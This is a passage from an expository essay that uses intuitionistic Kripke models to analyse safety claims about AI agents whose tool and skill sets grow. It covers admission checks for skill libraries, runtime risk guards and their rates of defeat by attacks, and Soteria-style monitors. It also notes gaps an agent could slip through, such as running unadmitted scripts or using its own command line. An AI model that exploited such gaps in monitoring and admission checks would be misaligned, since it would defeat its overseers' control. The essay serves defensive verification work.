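- If s forces A, it forces the conclusion.
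- If s does not force A, then for each action a in D it must force B(a), because it forces B(a) ∨ A.
- By persistence, every later stage also forces B(a) for each a in D. No later stage has any other action, so s forces ∀x B(x), and therefore the conclusion. ∎

The last step fails in the alarm model because r₁ has an action that r₀ lacks. If the script were also in the domain at r₀, r₀ would not force claim 1, since the script is unsafe and the alarm is off.

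A modeller who imitates growth with a constant domain and a predicate "acquired" can still express the difference. Stage r₀ forces "each action, if acquired, is safe or the alarm is on" but not "every acquired action is safe, or the alarm is on". The principle does not let us infer the second sentence from the first, because the "or" in the first is inside an "if".

The company might flag individual actions instead of using an alarm. The corresponding inference goes from "each action is safe or flagged" to "all actions are safe, or some action is flagged". Fitting shows in *A Mistake on My Part* that this version of the principle is equivalent to the one above. Matsuda and Takagi (2022) refute the principle in *What Kinds of Connectives Cause the Difference between Intuitionistic Predicate Logic...* with a model of the same shape as the alarm model, with one individual at the first stage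 and two at the second.

They also point out that, among "not", "and", "or" and "if", only "or" can make an inference's validity depend on whether domains expand or stay constant. An inference without "or" is valid for expanding domains exactly when it is valid for constant ones. Fitting had shown the same for formulas without "for all" in a 1969 dissertation. A reviewer who suspects that a safety argument has treated a growing tool set as fixed can therefore focus on steps that combine "for all" with "or".

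Andrzej Grzegorczyk introduced models with a constant domain in 1964, independently of Kripke. Mints, Olkhovikov and Urquhart (2012) recount in *Failure of interpolation in the intuitionistic logic of constant domains* that he offered them as a "philosophically plausible formal interpretation of intuitionistic logic". He noticed that these models validate the constant-domain principle, which intuitionistic logic cannot prove, and proposed different rules for "or" and "there is" that removed the mismatch.

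This left open whether constant domains add anything beyond the principle. Dov Gabbay wrote to Fitting to ask, and in March 1969 Fitting replied firmly that they do. He had wrongly trusted a natural-looking proof system that could prove one of two equivalent formulas but not the other. By the time of a conference in Manchester that August, Sabine Görnemann had proved that constant domains add nothing more. Intuitionistic logic plus the principle proves exactly the formulas that hold in all constant-domain models. Görnemann published the result in *A logic stronger than intuitionism* (1971), which also credits independent proofs to Gabbay and to D. Klemke, who had conjectured it.

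Even when a domain is constant, the principle may not help an auditor find out which part of an "or" claim is true. For example, for every number n, either a skill sends no data out in its first n steps or it sends data out at some point, and running it for n steps shows which to assert. The principle turns this into "either the skill never sends data out, or it does at some point". If every proof of an "or" claim revealed which part holds, a computer could use such proofs to decide whether any given program ever does a certain thing, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible. Aschieri (2018), in *On Natural Deduction for Herbrand Constructive Logics III*, uses an argument of this kind to show that proofs in intuitionistic arithmetic no longer always reveal which part holds once the principle is added. Proofs in the pure logic of constant domains still do, because without arithmetic they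 have to treat all individuals alike.

Mints and colleagues found another weakness in the logic of constant domains, which is that it lacks the interpolation property. Logicians had twice published mistaken proofs that it has this property. A logic has the interpolation property if, whenever A implies B, some statement that uses only the predicates common to both follows from A and implies B. With this property, a supplier and a customer who describe an agent in partly different terms could divide a safety proof at a statement that both understand.

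A modeller who uses bi-intuitionistic logic can also introduce the constant-domain principle by accident. This logic adds a connective that can express "at this stage or an earlier one, A held and B did not", which would be useful for describing an agent's history. Olkhovikov and Badia (2022), in *Craig Interpolation Theorem fails in Bi-intuitionistic Predicate Logic*, explain that the principle is a theorem of the logic in its usual form. Anyone who uses this logic to reason about a growing tool set can therefore derive claim 2 from claim 1 and reach a false conclusion. *Taking Bi-Intuitionistic Logic First-Order* (2024) gives the first sound and complete proof system that has the extra connective and allows domains to grow. For constant domains, Kirst and Shillito (2025), in *Completeness of First-Order Bi-Intuitionistic Logic*, gave a computer-checked completeness proof, replacing flawed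 proofs that had stood for almost fifty years.

A model may need the principle for some things and not for others. For example, if the company's set of bank accounts is fixed while the assistant gains new tools, one can apply the principle to "every account" but not to "every tool". Marquès shows that, in the general setting of topos theory, the logic becomes classical if the principle holds for every range that a quantifier can have, so a non-classical logic must restrict it.

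### Testing whether a condition does any work

A stage can force a conditional claim for reasons that have nothing to do with safety.

**The guard may be empty.** If auditors never vet anything, every stage forces "every vetted action is safe". Replacing the conclusion with its opposite tests for this. If the model also forces "every vetted action is unsafe", no action is ever vetted and both claims are vacuous. The test finds no problem in the four-stage model, since reading is vetted and safe. A guard can also be nearly empty in practice. If vetted skills account for 2% of what the agent runs, the claim covers very little of the agent's behaviour, so a safety report should give that share. Claim 1 is trivial in the same way if the alarm is always on, which can be ruled out by finding a stage at which it is off.

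**Vetting may be defined as safety.** In *ClawGuard* (2026), a language model inspects each skill before its first use, and only skills it judges safe may run. This is a reasonable filter, but if a report calls those skills vetted and also counts them as safe because of the same judgement, "every vetted action is safe" cannot fail, whatever the skills do. One can check for this by trying to describe a stage like s₄, at which an action has passed vetting and is unsafe. If the definitions rule out such a stage, the claim is true by definition; otherwise, it needs evidence from outside the vetting process that no such stage will occur. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* avoids the problem by stating separately what a correct skill must satisfy, then requiring a reviewer, a fuzz test (which feeds a program random inputs) or a formal analysis to demonstrate that the skill does so.

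**The condition may never come about.** Stage s₃ forces "if the library is locked, all actions are safe" even though the assistant already has a harmful script, because the company never locks the library on that branch. One can test for this by checking whether the stage forces the negation of the condition. Stage s₃ forces it, so the claim is useless there. Stage s₀ does not, because the library is locked at s₁. But s₀ does not force the double negation either, so the company could still lose the chance to lock the library. A report written at s₀ should therefore name the person who will lock it, give a date, and state which claims hold until then.

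A condition can also be met only formally. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* warns that operators under load approve every prompt, so requiring a person to approve every irreversible call may provide little protection. A company that relies on this approval could test it by adding some plainly harmful requests to the queue, with the calls themselves disabled, and counting how many the reviewers refuse.

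### What skill libraries check before admission

*A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) describes four kinds of check that a new skill may have to pass before it enters a library, and each kind supports a different guarded claim.

| Check | Example | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests in a sandbox | Voyager | The skill behaved as expected on the tested inputs |
| Review by a language model | EvoSkill | The description seemed clear, modular and not redundant |
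| Formal rules | SemiA | The skill's translation into logical rules satisfies stated safety conditions |
| Review by a person | AgentClick | An engineer approved the skill, perhaps after changing it |

Only the formal check is designed to test safety, and its guarded claim depends on whether the translation is faithful to the skill, which is harder to determine for written instructions than for code. The language-model reviews in the table assess quality, so a well-written harmful skill could pass. Li also describes checks that keep a skill if it proves useful, and notes that these require few resources but can admit harmful skills before enough evidence accumulates.

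Some libraries combine checks. SkillSec-Eval, described in *Agent Skill Security* (2026), rejects a submitted skill if its structure is faulty or its content is inconsistent. When the agent later searches for a skill, the system removes near-duplicates from the results. It also checks each skill for behaviour that doesn't match its description, such as a hidden network connection, and for permissions that the description doesn't justify.

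A skill's presence in a public marketplace is a poor guard. *SoK* describes the ClawHavoc campaign, in which attackers placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in a major marketplace and stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It also cites a benchmark in which skills curated by people raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills the agents wrote themselves lowered them by 1.3. These figures measure usefulness, not safety, but they suggest that a company can limit its agent to curated skills without making it much less useful.

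An admission check covers only the version of the skill that was checked. ClawGuard treats a modified skill as new and inspects it again. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) proposes a separate software component that verifies each approved skill and checks its permissions whenever the agent loads it. The language model can select which skill to load but cannot skip the checks. This helps ensure that the skill that runs is the one the auditor approved, though the auditor may have been wrong to approve it.

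### Guards at the moment of use

Other conditions depend on the situation where the agent uses a skill. *SoK* includes such a condition in its definition of a skill, as a function that takes the agent's observations and current goal and returns whether the skill is appropriate. The answer can change over time, which violates heredity. The modeller can therefore make the check part of the action, so that the domain contains "submit the form after verifying consent" instead of "submit the form".

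SkillHarness stores conditions of this kind, which Chen and colleagues call risk guards. While the agent practises, its planner, a language model, looks for possible violations of a safety policy. The system turns these into guards, such as a requirement to verify the user's consent before submitting data. When the agent later considers using a skill, the planner judges whether its guards hold. If they don't, the agent doesn't use the stored procedure, and the planner works out the next steps itself.

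Each skill also includes successful procedures and lessons from failures, which together with the guards form the skill's boundary. The comparison below covers agents that set their own practice tasks. The unsafe skills were counted on ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark of company policies, and the attacks come from WASP.

| Method | Learned skills that broke the policies | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
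| No skills | – | 16.7% |
| SkillWeaver | 17 of 39 | 9.5% |
| SkillHarness | 1 of 46 | 1.2% |
| SkillHarness without boundaries | – | 10.8% |

The boundaries clearly help, but the last row does not isolate the effect of the guards, because it also removes the procedures and lessons. The count of unsafe skills is partly circular, because the guards come from the benchmark's policies and the reviewers judged the skills by those same policies. Chen and colleagues gave the policies to the competing methods too, so the comparison is fair, but 1 in 46 may underestimate harm that the policies do not mention. The attack results are better evidence because they measure whether an attacker succeeded.

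One unsafe skill in 46 is enough to refute "every learned skill is safe" for that library. The claim that every skill is safe when its guards hold could still be true, and the count does not test it. This guarded claim also doesn't cover the steps the language model improvises when the planner rejects a skill, which are actions too but have no guards. If nobody has defined a safety policy, SkillHarness stores no risk guards, so every skill meets its guards automatically.

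Because a language model judges the guards, their strength depends on the model. On WASP, attacks succeeded between 0% and 3.6% of the time against four of the five models tested, and 31.8% of the time against the fifth, MAI-UI-8B. OpenCUA-7B's low rate of 1.2% may partly reflect limited ability, since it completed only 21.4% of its tasks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that attacks unlike those seen in practice can get past the guards. A Kripke model of such an agent therefore needs a stage at which every guard seems to hold but the action is unsafe, unless someone can show that the guards cover unseen attacks.

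## Proving a claim about actions nobody has listed yet

In the four-stage model, checking every later stage shows whether a stage forces "all actions are safe". A real assistant that writes its own skills has far too many possible later stages to check, and nobody can examine a skill that does not exist yet. A proof can still cover such a skill if it relies only on facts that are true of every action the assistant could acquire.

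### Reasoning about an arbitrary action

To prove that the angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees, a geometer draws one triangle and uses only properties that all triangles share. The same method works for actions. We take an arbitrary action a, assume only what holds of every action, and prove that a is safe. Since a could have been any action, all actions are safe.

Suppose the bookkeeping company has established three premises:

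1. Nothing enters except by admission: ∀x Admitted(x).
2. Everything admitted was checked: ∀x (Admitted(x) → Checked(x)).
3. Everything checked is safe: ∀x (Checked(x) → Safe(x)).

The derivation is short:

- Let a be any action. By premise 1, a was admitted.
- By premise 2, a was checked.
- By premise 3, a is safe.
- The argument used nothing special about a, so ∀x Safe(x). ∎

*Quantification in Nonclassical Logic* (Gabbay, Shehtman and Skvortsov, 2012) gives the rule behind the last step: from A → B(x), infer A → ∀x B(x), provided that x is not free in A. This means that A must not assume anything about x in particular. Without this condition, one could go from "if x only reads files, x is safe" to "if x only reads files, all actions are safe".

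The derivation applies at every stage, although it doesn't mention stages. Suppose a stage s forces the three premises, and take any later stage t and any action a in the domain of t. By persistence, t forces the premises too, so they apply to a, and t forces Safe(a). This is what the rule for "all" requires of s. The argument works only if s forces each premise as a universal claim. If premise 2 only summarised an audit of the current skills, it would not apply to a skill that arrives at t.

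Without premise 1, the other two premises establish only the guarded claim that every admitted action is safe. A two-stage model shows this. At the first stage, the assistant can only read, and reading is admitted, checked and safe. At the second, it has also written a harmful script, which it runs from a temporary folder without submitting it for admission. Both stages still force premises 2 and 3, because the script is neither admitted nor checked. But the first stage does not force "all actions are safe", because the script at the second stage is unsafe.

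Some systems enforce premise 1 in software. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes Skilder, a server that handles all of an agent's tool calls. Skilder runs a call only if the tool belongs to a role that the agent has loaded, and the language model cannot skip this check. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, lets an agent draft a new skill in a separate development environment. Before the skill can run in the working system, it must have a declaration of its inputs, outputs and network access, pass static analysis and testing, and be signed.

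AgenticOS would support premise 2 as well as premise 1, but neither system establishes premise 3, since a harmful skill might pass every test. Premise 1 also holds only where the software has control. If an agent behind Skilder also had its own command line, it could act without going through the server. The admission process in AgenticOS does not cover what the agent does in the development environment. The modeller has to include such actions in the domain or state that the claim excludes them.

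### Induction over the ways of acquiring actions

Premise 3 is the hardest of the three to justify, because it requires a check that never passes an unsafe skill. When an agent builds new actions out of old ones, one can sometimes derive the safety of the new from the safety of the old. To show that every action the agent will ever have has a property P, one shows two things:

- **Base:** every action at the first stage has P.
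- **Step:** for each way of acquiring an action, the new action has P if the actions it is built from have P.

Every action at the first stage has P. If every action has P after n acquisitions, the same holds after n + 1, because the next acquisition adds an action with P and the old actions keep P by heredity. So every action has P after any number of acquisitions.

A tool that someone installs from outside is not built from the agent's existing actions, so we have to prove directly in the installation step that the tool has P. Outside tools therefore still need to be checked, but induction saves us from checking each skill that the agent builds from them.

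The list of ways to acquire actions must be complete, which is premise 1 in another form. Each new action must also be built only from actions the agent already has. A skill that calls itself breaks this rule because it is one of its own parts. The inductive step then shows only that the skill has P if it and its other parts have P, which is true even if the skill lacks P. For such a skill, one can instead use induction over the steps it carries out while running.

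### A spending limit

Suppose no action should spend more than 100 euros. The assistant starts with two actions, ordering paper and ordering toner, which cost 60 euros each, and it can store any sequence of its actions as a new skill. In a proof by induction, the base case holds because each order costs less than 100 euros. The inductive step fails because a skill that orders paper and then toner spends 120 euros.

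The company can repair the argument by keeping a running total of what the assistant has spent this month and letting P mean "if the total is at most 100 euros when the action starts, it is at most 100 euros when the action ends". With the current payment tool, the two orders do not have this property, since either one would raise a total of 60 euros to 120. The base therefore fails, and the company has to change the tool. If the tool refuses any payment that would take the total above 100 euros, both orders have P.

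The step then holds too, because if the total is at most 100 euros at the start of a sequence, it is still at most 100 after the first action, therefore also after the second, and so on to the end. In the example, the first order raises the total to 60 euros and the tool rejects the second.

| Property | Order paper | Order toner | Paper, then toner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends at most 100 euros | yes | yes | no |
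| Keeps the total within 100 euros, old payment tool | no | no | no |
| Keeps the total within 100 euros, new payment tool | yes | yes | yes |

The new property also obeys heredity. It describes what an action does from every permitted starting total, so later spending cannot overturn it.

Any further way of combining actions needs its own step in the proof. If the assistant can run two orders at the same time, both may read a total of 0 before either has added its 60 euros, and both payments go through. To prevent this, the payment tool must read and update the counter in one uninterruptible operation. The check on newly installed tools must also reject any tool that resets the counter or spends money without using it.

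### Skills built only from approved tools

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Roitman (2026) recommends that the skills an agent writes use only tools from its approved set. Roitman argues that the agent then "cannot synthesize capabilities that exceed its original scope".

The spending example shows that whether the claim is true depends on what "scope" means. Both orders are approved, and the skill that combines them uses nothing else. If the scope is everything that some sequence of approved tools can do, the claim is true. Induction proves it, because joining such sequences produces another sequence of approved tools. But this definition puts spending 120 euros within the scope from the first day, although nobody had approved it. If the scope consists of the limits that an auditor checked for each tool, such as 100 euros per action, the claim is false.

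The restriction is therefore useful for limits that still hold when tools are combined. If none of the approved tools can reach the network, a skill built only from them cannot reach it either. Limits on data often do not hold in this way because, as *Scan Before You Install* (2026) explains, permission to read data does not limit where a program then sends it. In addition to the restriction, Roitman recommends testing each new skill in a sandbox and having a person approve it.

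### Cars joining a road

Engineers have used induction of this kind for traffic, with new cars in place of new actions. Platzer (2012), in *A Complete Axiomatization of Quantified Differential Dynamic Logic for Distributed Hybrid Systems*, proved that cars in a simple control system never collide, even if any number of new cars join the road. In this logic, [α]φ means that φ holds in every state that the system α can reach. The traffic system repeats three operations any number of times:

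1. A new car n appears.
2. A test lets the system continue only if n is compatible with every car on the road.
3. All the cars move for some length of time.

Platzer found out what "compatible" has to mean by attempting a proof and seeing what remained to be shown. Suppose all the cars brake equally hard. The braking then cancels out when one compares two cars, so after t seconds the gap between them is

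initial gap + t × (speed of the front car − speed of the rear car).

The gap never closes if the front car is at least as fast as the rear one. But if the rear car is 20 metres behind and 5 metres per second faster, it hits the front car after 4 seconds, unless one of them has stopped by then. So starting from different positions isn't enough to prevent a crash, even when everyone brakes.

The proof uses the rule that a condition holds after any number of repetitions if it holds at the start and one repetition preserves it. Here the condition is that any two cars are compatible. The test preserves it when a car joins, and the laws of motion preserve it while the cars move.

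The test compares each new car with every car already present, while many admission checks for skills examine each skill by itself. A comparison with existing skills could have caught the skill that shares folders, which became dangerous only because the agent could already list the folders with salary records. For cars, comparing pairs is enough, because a collision involves two cars and the proof shows that compatible pairs stay compatible. Some skills, however, may do harm only when three or four are combined. Platzer also warns against assuming that a road is safe because every group of four neighbouring cars is. Two overlapping groups may each have a safe manoeuvre, but the cars may still crash if the manoeuvres conflict.

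Platzer's logic is classical and has a constant domain. Every possible car is in the domain from the start, and a flag E(i) is 1 if car i is on the road and 0 otherwise. A claim about all existing cars has the form ∀i (E(i) = 1 → …), like a claim about all "acquired" actions. The flag can also return to 0 when a car leaves, which heredity would not allow. So induction over newcomers works without expanding domains, but only if every car passes the test before joining. This condition can't be enforced as strictly on a road as in software.

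### Which tools Soteria covers

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) applies formal proof directly to AI agents. The Soteria system gives each tool a contract stating what must be true of its inputs and what will be true of its outputs. It also turns a company's policies into formulas about the sequence of tool calls. One formula for an airline says that before cancelling any reservation, the agent must confirm that the customer has not yet flown on it. The agent writes a plan, and an automatic verifier called Dafny checks that every path through the plan satisfies the contracts and formulas. While the agent works, a monitor blocks any call that would violate a contract or formula.

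On 207 tasks with four language models, Soteria's agents broke none of the formulas, while the best rival result on any benchmark was breaking at least one formula in 7% of tasks. The monitor blocks violations by design, so this mainly confirms that it works. A more informative result is that Soteria's agents also completed more tasks without violations than agents using the best rival method, by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points depending on the model and benchmark.

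The guarantee covers a given set of tools, each with a contract, and new procedures built from them. A plan can call a smaller plan as if it were a tool. The verifier then relies only on the smaller plan's contract, much as the induction step relies only on the properties of an action's parts. In one test, 65 of 68 plans passed verification when the agent could reuse smaller plans, compared with 38 of 60 when it could not. The proofs assume that the tools behave as their contracts state, and Soteria rejects plans that contain loops.

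The guarantee doesn't cover a newly connected tool until someone writes a contract for it and extends the policy formulas. The formulas refer to tools by name, so the airline's rule covers calls to its existing cancellation tool but would not cover calls to a new tool that also cancels reservations. He and colleagues spent a few hours per benchmark formalising the policies, producing sets of 24, 33 and 41 formulas. When they audited the results, they found that some formulas were wrong or missing. A company whose agent gains a tool every week would have to keep repeating this work.

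### Classical steps that can fail

Someone who proves claims about later stages has to avoid some steps that classical logic allows. Take only s₀ and s₃ from the four-stage model, so that the harmful script is the only thing the assistant can still acquire. Neither stage forces "all actions are safe", so s₀ forces "not all actions are safe". Classical logic would let us conclude that some action is not safe:

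¬∀x Safe(x) → ∃x ¬Safe(x).

But the only actions at s₀ are reading and drafting, and both are safe. An employee who drew the classical conclusion might search the agent's current tools for an unsafe action it hasn't acquired yet.

Other classical steps fail in similar models:

| Classical step | Where it fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Either all actions are safe or some action is not: ∀x Safe(x) ∨ ∃x ¬Safe(x) | s₀ in the full four-stage model | The script may still arrive, and both present actions are safe |
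| ¬¬∃x Pays(x) → ∃x ¬¬Pays(x) | s₀ in a model with only s₀, s₁ and s₂ | "Pay" can always still arrive, but reading and drafting will never pay |
| Proof by contradiction: ¬¬∀x Safe(x) → ∀x Safe(x) | A stage with a harmless but unchecked script, followed by a stage at which an auditor has shown it to be safe | At the first stage nobody has shown that the script is safe |

Gabbay and colleagues call the second of these formulas the Markov principle and note that it depends on how a model's domains are constructed. The inference about the alarm also belongs on this list. It fails when an unsafe action can arrive later and set off the alarm.

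Many familiar steps remain valid. "Some action is not safe" implies "not all actions are safe", and "no action is unsafe" is equivalent to "each action is not unsafe".

### Every action will be checked, but never all of them

Suppose an agent writes one skill a day, and the auditor checks each skill the day after it appears. The stages form an endless chain:

| Stage | Domain | Checked |
|---|---|---|
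| 0 | a₀ | none |
| 1 | a₀, a₁ | a₀ |
| 2 | a₀, a₁, a₂ | a₀, a₁ |
| n | a₀, …, aₙ | all except aₙ |

The double negation shift is the inference

∀x ¬¬Checked(x) → ¬¬∀x Checked(x).

Every stage of the chain forces the first part of the inference. Each action aₖ becomes checked at stage k + 1 and stays checked, so no stage forces that it is not checked. But no stage forces "all actions are checked", because the newest action at each stage is still unchecked. Every stage therefore forces the negation of that claim, so the second part of the inference fails.

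The company can truthfully promise that every skill will be checked, although it will always be running an unchecked one. The backlog never exceeds one skill, so a report on its length would not reveal a problem. To claim that all the agent's skills are checked, the company has to keep each new skill out of use until the check is done, as premises 1 and 2 require.

No model with finitely many stages can refute the double negation shift. In such a model, every stage leads to a last stage, one with nothing after it. Suppose a stage s forces ∀x ¬¬A(x), and take any later stage t.

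- From t one can reach a last stage m. By persistence, m forces ¬¬A(a) for every action a in its domain.
- The only stage later than m is m itself, so m can force ¬¬A(a) only if it forces A(a).
- So m forces ∀x A(x), and therefore t does not force ¬∀x A(x).
- Since t could be any later stage, s forces ¬¬∀x A(x). ∎

Cutting the chain off at some stage N does not help. Nobody checks aN in the shorter model, so its last stage forces "aN is not checked", and the first part of the inference fails. If we add a final stage at which the auditor has checked every action, both parts hold.

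A countermodel also needs infinitely many actions. If the agent could only ever acquire finitely many, one could move to a stage after which no more arrive, and from there to a stage where the auditor has checked them all. No real agent runs forever, but an infinite chain of stages is still a better model than a finite one for a company that has no date by which checking will catch up.

### What provers and countermodel searches can settle

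*Logics of Intuitionistic Kripke-Platek Set Theory* (2020) states that a first-order formula can be derived in intuitionistic logic exactly when it holds at every stage of every Kripke model. Soundness makes proofs reliable, because a stage that forces the premises of a derivation also forces its conclusion. Completeness means that a formula with no derivation fails at some stage of some model. If that formula has no quantifiers, it fails in a finite model.

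The theorem is about all Kripke models, but a company usually has one particular model in mind. That model may force "all actions are safe" because of a detail that the premises leave out. In that case, nobody can derive the claim from the premises, and completeness guarantees a countermodel in which the premises hold and the claim fails. This countermodel can show what is missing. The model with the script in a temporary folder does this for premise 1.

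Induction needs an extra principle, because no set of first-order premises can state that the agent acquires each action after finitely many acquisitions. A first-order prover can check the base case and the induction step, but a person has to add the principle that lets it derive the conclusion from them. Platzer's logic has its own induction rule. Its completeness is only relative, meaning that its rules can prove every valid formula if all the true facts about the differential equations for the cars' motion are given.

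Adding assumptions about the order of the stages can also make the usual quantifier rules incomplete, which means a modeller cannot use them to prove some formulas that hold in every suitable model. Gabbay and colleagues list several logics with this problem, including intermediate logics that limit how many stages can follow one another and the modal logic S4.2, which describes branches that can always meet again.

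Even without such assumptions, no program can decide every case. *Recursive inseparability of classical theories...* (Rybakov, 2025) studies formulas with two variables and one predicate that applies to a single action at a time, such as "is safe". Intuitionistic logic is undecidable for these formulas, even without negation. Classical logic, by contrast, is decidable whenever each predicate applies to one individual at a time, however many variables there are.

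Rybakov also proved the undecidability result for stages that form a single line. It applies to formulas with two variables, one predicate that relates two actions, and any number of predicates that apply to a single action. With only one variable, the problem is decidable for such lines. For the endless chain of stages 0, 1, 2 and so on, the same two-variable language does not even have a proof system that proves exactly the formulas that hold in all models on that chain.

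One can run two programs side by side, one looking for a proof and the other for a finite countermodel. If either search succeeds, the question is settled. For a formula like the double negation shift, which has no proof and no finite countermodel, both would run forever. Rybakov shows that no program that always halts can accept every valid formula and reject every formula that fails in some model with finitely many stages, even if it may give any answer for formulas like the double negation shift.

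*Implementing the First-Order Logic of Here and There* (2026) describes nanoCoP-i 2.0 as one of the fastest provers for first-order intuitionistic logic. The prover first searches for a classical proof, then uses labels collected during the search to test whether that proof is also valid intuitionistically.

The Python package unicode-fol-kit searches for countermodels among Kripke models with expanding domains (*Source code for unicode_fol_kit.semantics.intuitionistic*). By default, it tries models with at most three stages and two individuals besides those the formula names. That is enough to refute the step from "not all actions are safe" to "some action is not safe", which needs only two stages and two actions. Any countermodel it returns refutes the formula, but finding none does not prove a formula with quantifiers. The documentation points out that raising the limits cannot produce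 a countermodel to the double negation shift, because that formula holds in every finite model.

The documentation calls the search a decision procedure for formulas without quantifiers, but some of these formulas fail only in models with four or more stages, so the default limit can be too low. The program also does not accept function terms, so a modeller describing the spending example would have to replace the term "the sequence of x and y" with a predicate such as "z is the sequence of x and y".

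## Whether a growing set of actions requires intuitionistic logic

Several classical inferences fail in Kripke models with expanding domains, but growth alone does not rule out classical logic. Platzer used classical logic to prove that cars never collide, however many join the road. For an agent, the choice of logic depends on whether its possible developments can always reach a common later state, and on whether the facts about its future actions are already settled.

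### The case for classical logic

On the classical view, "all actions" covers one fixed collection that already contains every action the agent could ever have. Georg Cantor, the founder of set theory, held that a quantity can vary only within a fixed range. By this reasoning, if a company promises that every skill its assistant ever writes will be safe, it must already have a definite range of skills in mind.

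A fixed range of possible skills is easy to define for software. A skill stored as code is a finite file, and the set of all possible finite files stays the same as an agent's library grows to include more of them.

Nobody could inspect all of these files, but classical logic does not require that anyone can. *Actual and Potential Infinity* (Linnebo and Shapiro, 2019) gives the example of the digits of π. A fixed rule determines every digit, so a run of twelve 5s either occurs somewhere or does not, although nobody will ever write them all out. Similarly, if fixed rules determine which skills an agent can build and what each one does, "some skill it can build leaks data" is already true or false, even if the agent never builds such a skill.

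### Dummett's objection

The philosopher Michael Dummett argued that classical logic is not justified for a domain that one can always extend. He called a concept *indefinitely extensible* if it comes with a method that, given any definite collection of its instances, produces another instance outside that collection. The concept of a set is a standard example, because from any definite collection of sets one can form a set that is not in it.

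In classical semantics, a universal claim is true or false because of its instances. "All twelve invoices are correct" is true if each of the twelve is correct. Dummett objects that an indefinitely extensible concept has no definite range of instances that could settle whether a universal claim is true. In *How high the sky?* (2018), Wright reconstructs the argument and concludes that a universal claim about the instances of such a concept can be true or false only because of the concept itself or the rules for constructing those instances.

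Wright illustrates this with a row of figures that changes in tiny steps from a red circle to an orange ellipse. Some figures in the middle may be borderline cases of both "red" and "round", and then nothing settles whether all the red figures are round. But if the person who made the row followed an instruction to change the colour faster than the shape, so that every figure of borderline colour is still definitely round, then all the red figures are round because of that instruction.

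Similarly, nobody has decided which tools suppliers will offer next year or which of them a company will connect to its assistant. If "every tool the assistant ever has keeps customer data inside the company" is true today, it is true because of a rule, such as one that makes the network block all outgoing customer data. Without such a rule, nothing yet makes the claim true, and perhaps nothing makes it false either.

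Dummett's definition is circular, because a "definite" collection is one that is not indefinitely extensible. Wright avoids this by making extensibility relative to a property such as being finite. Suppose the assistant builds skills by running tools from a fixed set in sequence. Given any finite list of these skills, adding a step to the longest one produces a skill that is not on the list, so the skills are extensible with respect to finite lists. This method fails for infinite lists, which may have no longest skill, and the infinite list of all finite sequences leaves nothing out. Anyone who accepts infinite collections as definite can therefore use classical logic for these skills.

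Dummett's argument also assumes that a domain is only as definite as our concept of it, which someone who believes in an independent mathematical reality can reject. The assumption is easier to accept for the assistant's future tools, because people have not chosen them yet. The argument is therefore more convincing for tools that come from outside than for skills that the agent builds from a fixed set.

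### Cook's reply

In *The Logic of Potential Infinity* (2024), Cook replies that a domain can be potentially infinite without limiting us to intuitionistic logic. Cook gives two accounts of what it means for a concept to be potentially infinite, then constructs a Kripke structure in which the natural numbers satisfy both. The logic of this structure is much stronger than intuitionistic logic.

The arrangement of a model's stages can strengthen its logic even if the domains grow. Incurvati gives two examples of this:

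- If the stages form a single line, "if A then B, or if B then A" holds for any claims A and B. Ironically, the resulting logic bears Dummett's name as well as Gödel's, because Dummett gave axioms for it in 1959.
- If any two stages have a common later stage, "not A, or not not A" always holds. If no stage forces A, every stage forces "not A". If some stage v forces A, then every stage shares a later stage with v, where A is still forced, so every stage forces "not not A".

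Intuitionistic logic proves neither of these laws. Classical logic is stronger still, because it proves the law of excluded middle, which can fail even in a model with only two stages, one after the other.

Cook's structure is a counterexample to the general claim that potential infinity requires intuitionistic logic. It is less useful for an agent that may develop in incompatible directions. In the earlier four-stage model, the branch with the mail account and the branch with the script have no later stage in common, and both of the laws above fail.

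### Liberal and strict potentialism

Linnebo and Shapiro trace the disagreement to a question about truth that divides *potentialists*, who hold that mathematical objects come into being in stages, through a process that never finishes. *Liberal* potentialists hold that the truths about this process are already fixed. *Strict* potentialists hold that truths also have to be settled in stages, so something available at some stage must make each of them true.

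Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If there is a counterexample, the conjecture becomes false at the stage where that number appears. If there isn't one, the liberal potentialist can say that the conjecture is true because the process will never produce a counterexample. The strict potentialist needs something that makes it true at a particular stage, when most numbers do not exist yet.

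Linnebo and Shapiro find an answer in the mathematician Hermann Weyl, who held that a claim about all numbers can be true because of what it is to be a number. Similarly, every atom of gold has 79 protons because of what gold is, so nobody has to check each atom. They make this precise with a definition that the logician Stephen Kleene introduced in 1945. A program makes "every number has property A" true if, given any number, it computes something that makes A true of that number. The program is finite, so it can be available at an early stage. Every theorem of intuitionistic arithmetic has a program of this kind, but some theorems of classical arithmetic do not.

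For the bookkeeping assistant, a procedure for proving that any given new skill respects the spending limit could play the same role. It could exist on the first day and cover skills the assistant has not written yet. If the company has neither such a procedure nor a rule that restricts new skills, a strict potentialist has no reason to say that the claim is already settled.

This argument for intuitionistic logic does not depend on the traditional intuitionist view that being true means having a proof. An engineer can believe that each existing file either leaks data or doesn't, whether or not anyone has checked, and still take the strict view about tools that nobody has chosen.

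### The mirroring theorems

Liberal potentialists can use classical logic because of a theorem that links ordinary claims to claims about stages. The theorem uses a translation that replaces "for all" with □∀ ("at every later stage, for all") and "there is" with ◇∃ ("at some later stage, there is"), and leaves the connectives unchanged. Under the Gödel translation, by contrast, a "there is" claim is true only if the present domain contains an example.

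Besides domains that never lose members, the theorem makes two assumptions:

- *Basic facts are stable.* If a basic fact holds of an action, it always will, and if it does not hold, it never will.
- *Developments converge.* If the agent can reach two different stages from the same stage, those two have a common later stage.

The *classical mirroring theorem* states that, under these assumptions, a conclusion follows from its premises in classical logic exactly when the translated conclusion follows from the translated premises in the modal logic S4.2. S4.2 is S4 plus the principle ◇□A → □◇A, which expresses convergence.

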